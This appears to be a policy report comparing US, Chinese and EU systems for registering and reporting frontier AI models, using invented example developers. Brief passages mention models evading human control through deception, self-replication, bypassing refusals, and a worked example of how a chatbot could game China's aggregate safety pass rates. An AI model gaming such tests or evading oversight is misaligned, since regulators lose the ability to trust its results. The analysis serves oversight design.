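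Since 2003, the Federal Select Agent Program has regulated American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program. A laboratory that applies must list its facilities, the agents it wants to hold, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Inspectors then visit to verify this information and check that the laboratory follows the rules. The laboratory may acquire the agents only after it passes and receives a certificate.

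An FBI unit checks the records of everyone who seeks access, and each check is valid for three years. Laboratories need permission for every transfer. They must immediately report any theft, loss or release of an agent, and a worker's exposure to an agent counts as a release.

At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program covered 230 organisations and 8,902 people with access. That year it carried out 196 inspections and approved people for access 4,210 times, while the FBI unit identified 18 people who were legally barred. Laboratories reported nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. The program approved 231 transfers of agents and referred 14 matters to the FBI, but it did not suspend or revoke any registrations. In 2025, when a lapse in government funding limited its work for 43 days, it issued 164 final inspection reports (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

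According to the program, none of the releases in 2024 made anyone ill, and work in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness among the general public since 2003. This record is encouraging, but it is reported by the agency that runs the system and does not show what would have happened without it. The 273 reports are better evidence of what the register adds. Few outsiders would otherwise have learned of these mistakes, and the program can use the reports to improve laboratory practice before a mistake kills someone.

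Prior approval can be slow. At the start of 2024, the program had 12 applications pending from earlier years, two of them from 2019. During the year it approved one of those two, and the applicant withdrew the other. The delays may have been justified, for example by unfinished buildings, but a comparable wait would outlast several generations of AI models.

The register also misses some facilities that hold select agents. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, an article on a training website, cites a federal notice that reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents since 2003 in facilities without the required registration. Inspections of registered laboratories do not reveal agents held elsewhere. The program also learns about agents from diagnostic laboratories, which must notify it when they identify one, even if they are not registered themselves.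 These laboratories and registered organisations together sent 1,484 such notifications in 2024.

### Why model weights are harder to track

A laboratory can count its vials and report a loss if one is missing. A thief who copies Plover's weights leaves the original in place, so Tern may never notice the theft. Pathogens can multiply too, but growing them takes equipment and skill, and moving them means carrying physical material. Anyone with a fast internet connection can send weights abroad quickly.

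If Tern published Plover's weights, the register entry would still identify the developer, but not the thousands of people who might hold copies. Those people would not violate the ban on unregistered models, because Plover is registered. A requirement to get permission for each transfer, like the one the laboratories must meet, would be useless once the weights were public.

A model trained to imitate a larger one can also stay below every threshold. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers spent less than $600 in 2023 training Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. The example shows why a register of large training runs would miss many models derived from the registered ones. It does not prove that anyone can cheaply copy a frontier model, because later research found that this method did not match the larger model's abilities.

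Some features of the laboratory program would still work for AI. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips for months, which makes it harder to hide than a vial. The employees who can access unreleased weights are also few enough to vet. McKernon and colleagues suggest background checks and access records for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction. A register can reliably cover the original developers and their staff, but it can't be used to track a model once copies spread.

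### Objections to a register

Any central file on the most advanced models would attract spies. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records. Plover's entry contains no weights, but it would help an attacker because it describes how Tern protects them and mentions that testers found ways past the model's refusals. The usual reply is that the government should collect less information, delete it sooner and let fewer people see it, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend. That is convincing for chip locations, which the government can do without, but less so for security measures and failed tests, which officials have good reason to want. Officials could instead read the most sensitive details at the developer's office and keep only a summary.

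Critics can also suspect that a register would favour the leading companies. Hadfield had advised OpenAI since 2018, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the licensing paper. But the proposed thresholds exempted most small developers, and completing an entry like Plover's costs little compared with training the model. The ban on using unregistered models could still burden companies below the thresholds, because cautious customers would want proof of exemption. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give large clients such guarantees. If a short standard declaration were enough, the cost would be small. A licensing system with long waits would be a much greater obstacle to newcomers than a register.

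The objection that a register records facts without reducing risk is harder to answer. Registering Plover does not make it safer. The 2024 design even gives Tern a slight reason to test less, because Tern must report the results of any tests it has run but does not have to run any. The plan was to require tests once better ones existed.

Officials could nevertheless use the entries to respond faster. Suppose researchers discovered that models of a particular design could easily be tricked into writing malicious software. The office could look up which registered models had that design and call their developers the same day. Without a register, it would first have to find out which companies to ask.

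Hadfield and colleagues also argued that the duty to register would expose developers with bad intentions, since honest ones would comply and the rest would merit a closer look. But officials can investigate an unregistered developer only if they learn of it from a source other than the register. If the developer sells its model, a customer may notice the missing entry. Otherwise, officials would need reports from someone else, such as the companies that rent out chips.

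## The US federal reporting order of 2023 and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to start collecting much of the information that the advocates of a register wanted. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can rely only on powers the president already has, and the next president can cancel it.

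### What section 4.2 required

The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the order, which the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November. It gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to do so. The term means a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

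The order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until Commerce chose its own:

- For most models, more than 10^26 operations in training.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations.
- For computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with all the machines in one data centre and network links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

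A cluster at the third threshold would contain about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at peak speed. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, even if they never trained a model. Tern Labs, the imaginary developer with 9,400 chips, would have had to report its Plover model but not its cluster.

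Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report any red-team results they had on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

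In this interim period, a developer that had run no such tests had nothing to report. The 2024 register design had the same weakness. Unlike that design, the order also covered models that a company never released, because it applied from the planning stage. The order gave Commerce no power to stop a training run.

### The survey and the proposed rule

Commerce sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the January survey as a pilot.

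The proposed rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), would have required a company to email the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. If Tern planned to start such a run in March, it would have to list it in its 15 January notice, which would cover plans up to mid-July. The bureau would then send questions, and Tern would have 30 days to answer. It would get 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven to clarify a complete one. Tern could start training in March regardless. Once it had no such activities to report, it would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

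Under the quarterly schedule, a run could start before the bureau heard of it. If Tern decided on 16 January to do the run and started in February, the bureau might not hear of it until 15 April.

The bureau's questions would cover the subjects listed in the order and any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. That last category was broad enough to include questions about, for example, a break-in at the company or a model that only its employees used.

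The proposal changed the thresholds slightly. It raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. It also no longer required all of a cluster's machines to be in one data centre, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between buildings. It left biological models to a separate survey.

The proposal also counted the operations in a training run, whereas the order counted the operations used to train a model. Plover took 3.6 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 7 × 10^25 in later training. Tern could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold, although together they exceed it. The proposal defined training to include both stages but did not specify whether to add their operations together, which California and New York later required.

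The duties would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and nonprofits were not exempt, but the bureau estimated that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) likewise described the order's reporting requirements as applying to systems more advanced than any at the time.

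### Objections to the legal basis and the burden

The order based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains that this law allows the president to require companies to prioritize federal contracts needed for national defense, and to offer them financial incentives to expand production. For the AI reports, Commerce relied on section 705, which lets the president demand information, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

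Commerce therefore had to justify its questions on defense grounds. It argued that the military's suppliers would build these models into their equipment, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable, steal or misuse them.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected that Biden had based the testing and reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, even though broader social concerns, such as discrimination and lost jobs, had driven the order. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt* warned that stretching the law would jeopardize its use in real emergencies. It quoted Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, who called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law."

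These are good reasons for Congress to narrow the act, but they don't show that Commerce broke it. Section 705 expressly covers reports and industry studies, and the survey recognisably fit that description. The objection would be much stronger against a power to approve models. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that a president would struggle to find a clear basis in the act for requiring a model to be vetted if it had little connection to a specific defense effort. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the act among the most promising existing powers, but concludes that a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

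The reporting burden looked small, although McKernon and colleagues objected to quarterly reports. The bureau estimated that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The estimate was uncertain because the bureau could ask open-ended questions, but even ten times as much work would be minor for a company training a frontier model.

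Secrecy was a more serious concern, since the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The act prohibits disclosure of the answers unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. This protected companies, but the public would normally learn nothing from the reports.

After reading the public comments on the proposal, the Institute for Law & AI thought a court challenge was unlikely. It expected the reporting duties to last unless the next administration changed policy.

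### The repeal and what became of the rule

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order with Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department had not finalized its reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a database entry based on a copy from November 2024, still lists the rule as a proposal.

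It is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposed rule. The rule is not among the department's completed actions in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal 2025, but that list may omit withdrawals of proposed rules. Withdrawal would make little practical difference, because a proposed rule is not binding and the order that called for it has been repealed.

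It is also unclear what Commerce did with the answers to its January 2024 survey. The ban on disclosing them comes from the Defense Production Act, so cancelling the order did not lift it. Any answers Commerce kept describe the models and plans of early 2024, so they are of little use for supervising current ones.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a new federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline had asked for 90 days and that the final order forbids agencies to require licences or prior clearance. Officials with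 this access can test a model themselves, which Biden's order did not provide for, but developers can refuse to grant it.

### The Senate bill of December 2024

A month before the repeal, Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, and a bipartisan group of four colleagues tried to put federal oversight into a statute, which no president could cancel alone. They introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616, U.S. Senate, 2024) on 19 December, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, so it had almost no chance of passing.

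The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and authorised $50 million for it. The office would have dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would therefore have considered a model's ability to copy itself to outside servers only if the model also posed one of these risks, whereas Biden's order had specifically asked for test results on self-replication. The bill covered models that were accessible to users in the United States, were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and were either general-purpose or designed for one of the five risk areas. It set no lower threshold for biological models.

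Developers would have had to follow the office's standards for red-team testing and federal standards for protecting model weights. Before releasing Plover, Tern would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The evaluation would have compared what the same person could do with and without Plover. If Plover's instructions for making a toxin had been no better than a library book's, they would have added nothing to what the person could do without the model.

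The office could then review the model within 90 days and prohibit its release if Tern had not sufficiently reduced the risks. Tern could ask for a second review, which could take another 90 days, or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Violating the act could cost up to $1 million a day, and anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

This was a veto power rather than a full licensing system, because the office did not have to review every model. The bill banned the release of models that the office had already prohibited, but it did not expressly make Tern wait, and it left the secretary to set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, Tern could have submitted its results on Monday and published the weights on Tuesday, after which a prohibition would have been nearly useless.

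The bill also relied heavily on the office's ability to write good tests. Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments begin mostly with broad principles and close supervision, because regulators had limited expertise and developers were better placed to improve safety practices. A standard evaluation would have made results easier to compare, but developers might have trained their models to pass it.

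### Duties on cloud providers and chip sellers

Biden's order had also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Providers would also have to obtain similar reports from foreign resellers of their services, and those resellers would have to check customers' identities and keep records of payments and internet addresses. In a message to Congress, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, Biden based these provisions on the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, so they did not depend on the Defense Production Act.

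The initial reporting threshold required both 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign company renting 9,400 H100 chips would have had less than a tenth of the required cluster capacity, so its provider would not have had to report the company, no matter how long it trained.

S. 5616 would have made cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips identify their foreign customers, find out who ultimately owned them and where they would use the product, and report suspicious transactions. These checks had no compute threshold for cloud services, so they could have applied to a small foreign business renting a server for its website. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report each facility's location and owner.

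Chip sellers already face export controls. In May 2025 Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide controls on advanced chips, days before it was due to take effect. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, imposes other controls*, a law firm's summary, notes that Commerce also warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a buyer would use the chips to train AI models. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), Commerce withdrew a separate draft rule in March 2026 that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. Officials can use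 export controls to keep chips from certain buyers, but not to learn what an American developer is training.

A cloud provider has some of that information. It knows who is paying, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the most computation the chips could have performed. If Tern rented 9,400 H100 chips for 100 days, they could have performed at most 8 × 10^25 operations, so Tern could not have reached 10^26 on those chips. Over 264 days, the maximum would be 2.1 × 10^26. Tern could then claim that the chips had averaged 45% of their peak speed, which would put its total just below 10^26, when they had averaged 50% and passed it. Officials could not detect the lie from the rental records alone, but they would have a reason to ask for Tern's logs.

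The provider may also be able to recognise training from the chips' activity. During training, thousands of chips exchange data in step for weeks, whereas the load from answering users' requests usually rises and falls with demand. But the provider can't see what the model learned or how it did in safety tests unless it can inspect the customer's files, so it could reveal that Tern had filed no report, but not that Tern had left a dangerous test result out of one.

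A developer can also split its work between providers so that none sees the total. Companies that train in their own data centres, as Google does, have no outside provider to check their figures. The customer checks in both the order and the bill applied only to foreigners, so if Tern, an American company, had rented its chips and reported nothing, its cloud provider would have had no duty under either to tell the government.

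## China's filing system for algorithms and generative AI

Companies in China had been filing descriptions of their algorithms with the government for almost three years when the United States cancelled its reporting order in January 2025. Convergence Analysis, a research group, described China's requirements in 2024 as the earliest and most comprehensive of their kind. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, runs two systems. The older one collects short descriptions of many kinds of algorithm. The newer one covers generative AI, and officials test a chatbot before the public can use it.

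### The algorithm filing

The older system is based on rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees next. Four government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, issued these rules on 31 December 2021 (China Law Translate, *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, 2022). They took effect the following March.

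A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation. The rules set no threshold for computing power or revenue. The filing requirement would cover a video feed that could spread a rumour to millions of people, but not software that schedules factory machines.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, quotes the filing duty. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the service's form and field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. It must also carry out a security assessment. Because the filing deadline falls after launch, the filing is a registration, not a licence. In late 2022 the government extended the same duties to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates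 text, images, sound or video.

The published part of a filing contains little information. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first 30 entries, which were usually one page with six short answers. The social media company Weibo gave a predictable explanation of how its list of trending topics works. It adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the sum by an interaction rate.

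Companies give the government more information than it publishes. Sheehan and Du found in the registry's user manual that companies must name every data set used for training and its source, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload their security self-assessment. Companies do not appear to hand over their code. None of the fields that Sheehan and Du describe covers training compute, though the manual did not show every page of the form.

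Officials may not understand everything they receive. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry worthwhile, because it would show officials what they did not know and give them a basis for demanding more. The regulator soon demanded more for generative AI.

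### The second filing for generative AI

China's interim measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 only repeats the earlier duties of providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, who must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. But the regulator used this article as the basis for a second, much stricter procedure. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed regarded the original algorithm filing as largely a formality, whereas the new one involved several rounds of direct testing. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

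The regulator has a lighter procedure for products that use someone else's model. If a travel agency adds an assistant to its app by connecting to a model that has already passed the full procedure, it only has to register the assistant with the local cyberspace office.

A national standard, in effect since 1 November 2025, describes how to assess a generative AI service for the filing. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which all offer such services, helped draft the standard. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the state, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest include violations of other people's rights, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and wrong or useless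 answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The main tests have minimum sample sizes and pass rates:

| Test | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
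| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. The test must include questions on topics such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so the chatbot has to discuss these topics acceptably.

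The pass rates apply to all the risks together, so a chatbot could fail every question on one risk and still pass. Suppose a company writes the minimum of 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on ethnic hatred. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. If the chatbot gave unacceptable answers to all 25 and to no others, it would score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same gap. With 20 questions on ethnic hatred in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a chatbot that answered those 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%. Officials might still catch such a chatbot in their own tests.

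### From application to launch

Suppose Egret, an imaginary company in Shanghai, has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. It begins with the ordinary algorithm filing. To prepare for the second filing, it compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it must update weekly, and banks of test questions, which it must update monthly. Egret may not train on data from a website if more than 5% of the material from that site is illegal or "unhealthy". It then runs the tests and corrects the model until it passes.

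In March, Egret applies through Shanghai's cyberspace office. Its application includes the security self-assessment, the user agreement, its data-labelling rules, the keyword list and the test questions. It also gives officials accounts for using the unreleased chatbot. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who tests the models. Some said that provincial offices do, others that these offices only forward the documents to the national regulator, and some lawyers believed that outside agencies do the testing. The regulator does not publish the testers' questions, but all of Bit Wise's sources expected the tests to focus on content.

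If the testers get the chatbot to joke about a national hero, Egret trains it further and submits it again, perhaps several times. Qian estimates in *China's AI Landscape* that the process typically takes two to five months, so Egret might hear back between May and August. Once the filing is complete, the chatbot receives a number and appears on a public list. Egret can then launch it, but must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

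Egret remains in contact with the regulator after the launch. The standard requires Egret to monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material, and repeat its own safety assessment after any important update.

### A filing that works as an approval

Scholars disagree about whether the filing is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise quotes both scholars. The evidence of repeated testing before launch favours Sheehan's view. For a public chatbot, the filing works as a licence to deploy but not to develop, since Egret needed nobody's consent to train the model.

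A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail the filing process, because it can adjust a model that falls short and try again. But the adjustments could take a year. The regulator publishes only completed filings, so the number of applicants that gave up is unknown. The Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The other 55% cannot all be counted as refusals, because around 60 of the 305 models came from research institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

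Apple's filing for Apple Intelligence, its AI features for iPhones, may have taken nearly 13 months. It was completed on 8 July 2026, according to a Hong Kong news report, etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). The 13-month estimate is right if the digits 20250616 in the filing number are the date the file was opened. In mid-October, the launch on mainland Chinese iPhones was still only expected, according to etnet, although the industry ministry's records for the newer iPhones already included the filing number. In November, Apple's filing was extended to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

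### The count and the changes of 2025 and 2026

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally. These figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's notice of 20 November. The numbers have grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
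|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the second from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed the filing, compared with 446 in all of 2025. ABC Color cautions that the total is not a count of models or companies. Baidu's ERNIE model, for example, has separate entries in the older algorithm registry for its consumer app and its business products.

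The regulator's workload is one reason to doubt that every test is thorough. In 2024, when only 190 models had passed, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full reviews to high-risk models. By comparison, the American rule proposed that year would have covered at most 15 companies.

The system has since expanded to new products. In July 2026 the regulator announced the first seven filings for generative AI that runs on the phone itself, including Apple's. According to etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026), three more followed in September, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions also took effect in July, and one such service completed the filing in September or October.

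Providers also have duties beyond filing. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, reports that since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. An emergency guide issued the same month covers serious incidents, such as large data leaks or grave violations of socialist core values. Providers should report such an incident immediately if it occurs five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have a bad influence on society.

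### Content control and catastrophic risk

The standard for the filing lists 31 risks, but the risk that a model might escape its developer's control is not among them. None of the standard's tests measures whether a model can break into a power company's network. The technical document that preceded the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (ETO AGORA's copy), also lists 31 risks, so the regulator's list did not get longer while models gained the ability to act on their own.

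Some catastrophic risks overlap with forbidden content. If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, assessors could mark the answer as a danger to national security or to people's health. But they would be marking only the answer, so a model that could produce the recipe but refused to would pass. That may be enough for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, as long as nobody can trick it, but not if the company publishes the weights, because others can then train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

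The American state laws have nearly the opposite priorities. A chatbot that insulted an ethnic minority or criticised the government would fall far below their threshold for catastrophic risk. The European Union's definition of systemic risk is closer to the Chinese list, since it could cover widespread discrimination. But China's government also decides which political opinions a model may express and treats dissent as a safety failure. A Western government that copied the procedure would need to replace most of the questions.

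The regulator could add other tests to the filing procedure, such as one for hacking ability, without building a new system. Chinese officials already have access to unreleased models and can delay a launch, and companies are used to submitting test results, but provincial offices would need experts to run a hacking test.

Chinese authorities have also shown signs of wider concern outside the filing system. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other bodies proposed expert ethics reviews for certain kinds of AI research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems and on steering public opinion. These reviews could take place before a product exists. That October, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that mentions ethics and risk monitoring. In July 2026 China's main planning agency spoke of speeding up work on a general AI law, according to the law firm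 Merits & Tree's monthly review, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### Enforcement and blind spots

The regulator enforces the filing requirement partly through campaigns. A 2025 campaign first targeted unfiled models, then AI-generated rumours, pornography and impersonation. In Shanghai, officials directed 15 large platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu and the shopping site Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products and advertising for them, as well as tools for cloning faces or voices without permission. By June 2025, platforms and AI services in the city had removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal material and over 2,700 AI agents, Mondaq reports. The national regulator reported action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to Merits & Tree.

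These numbers show that companies risk enforcement action if they ignore the rules. They are weaker evidence about the filing requirement itself, because the totals mix unfiled products with other violations and there is no estimate of how many unfiled products remain. Mondaq found that penalties nationwide were mainly for forbidden content and for failure to file or register.

Requiring services to display a filing number makes enforcement easier, because app stores and customers can look for it. Hadfield and colleagues hoped for a similar effect when they proposed banning the use of unregistered models. In China, the number usually also means that officials have tested the service, not just registered it.

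Outsiders can learn much about the industry from the filings. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records and found that private companies, rather than the state, were developing most of the models. New models also surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and products built on existing models had surged earlier. Nearly a third of the filed models were in Beijing at the start of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

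The public records contain much less information about any particular model. They generally list model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry even though they reason very differently. If Egret's second version were far better at hacking than its first, a reader of the list would see no change. Qian also notes that the system excludes military research, overseas services and models that companies use only internally. Egret could therefore train a much more powerful model and let its own engineers run it as an agent for a year without having to file anything.

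## The European Union: notification, the public list and the duties that follow

The European Union's AI Act applies earlier in a model's life than China's filing system. A developer that plans to offer a very large model in Europe must usually notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, before training begins. The notice matters mainly because of the precautionary duties that come with it, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026.

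The Act places these duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The duties apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to the companies that build products on it, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties.

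### Notice before training

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online copy, places a model in the category with heavier duties if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, and the Commission can change that figure through secondary legislation.

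The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the two-week limit for notifying the Commission. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a provider whose advance estimate falls below the compute threshold must keep monitoring the model's compute for the rest of its life, because later training could push it over the threshold.

The notice needs only the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an account of how the provider estimated it. Tern Labs, the imaginary developer, would report 1.1 × 10^26 operations for its Plover model and attach the calculation. The register that McKernon and colleagues designed in 2024 would also have recorded Plover's architecture, security measures and test results. In the EU, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can get much of this information from the technical documentation, which it has to request.

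Tern may argue in its notice that Plover, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Tern would normally try to show that Plover is not among the most advanced models, using benchmark scores or, if training is unfinished, forecast scores. Tern bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when Tern learns of the decision, but Tern must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

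The standard for this argument changes as the industry trains larger models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may look ordinary once competitors use 50 times as much, and its provider could then have a good case. Plover's case would be weaker, because the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and Plover exceeds it tenfold.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, compute and benchmark results, how autonomously it can act, which tools it can use and how many people use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

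The Commission could use this power to designate a distilled model, whose official compute total leaves out the training of the larger model it learned from. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, and can fine the provider.

The Commission has not made designation a priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal document that put off further rules on the designation criteria, along with several other measures. The Commission can still apply the annex as it stands, but a company with a capable model just below 10^25 operations has little guidance on whether to expect a designation.

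### The public list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one.

Article 52 doesn't specify what an entry must contain beyond the model itself. A list of names alone would still let a business customer check whether Tern had notified the Commission about Plover. But the article doesn't forbid anyone to use a model missing from the list, so the customer would have less reason to check than under the ban that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023.

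Trade secrets are a difficulty here because developers must give notice so early. If the Commission listed Plover as soon as it received the notice, Tern's competitors would learn of a model that Tern had not begun to train. The Commission could reasonably wait until release to list the model. After that, secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold the model's name, because anyone could buy the product.

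The list would also share a weakness with the Chinese one. The European Commission says in its published Q&A that it regards every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as the same model. If Tern gave Plover another year of reinforcement learning and sold the result under a new name, Tern would not have to send a new notice, even if the new version was far better at hacking. But it would have to reassess the risks.

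### The four duties in Article 55

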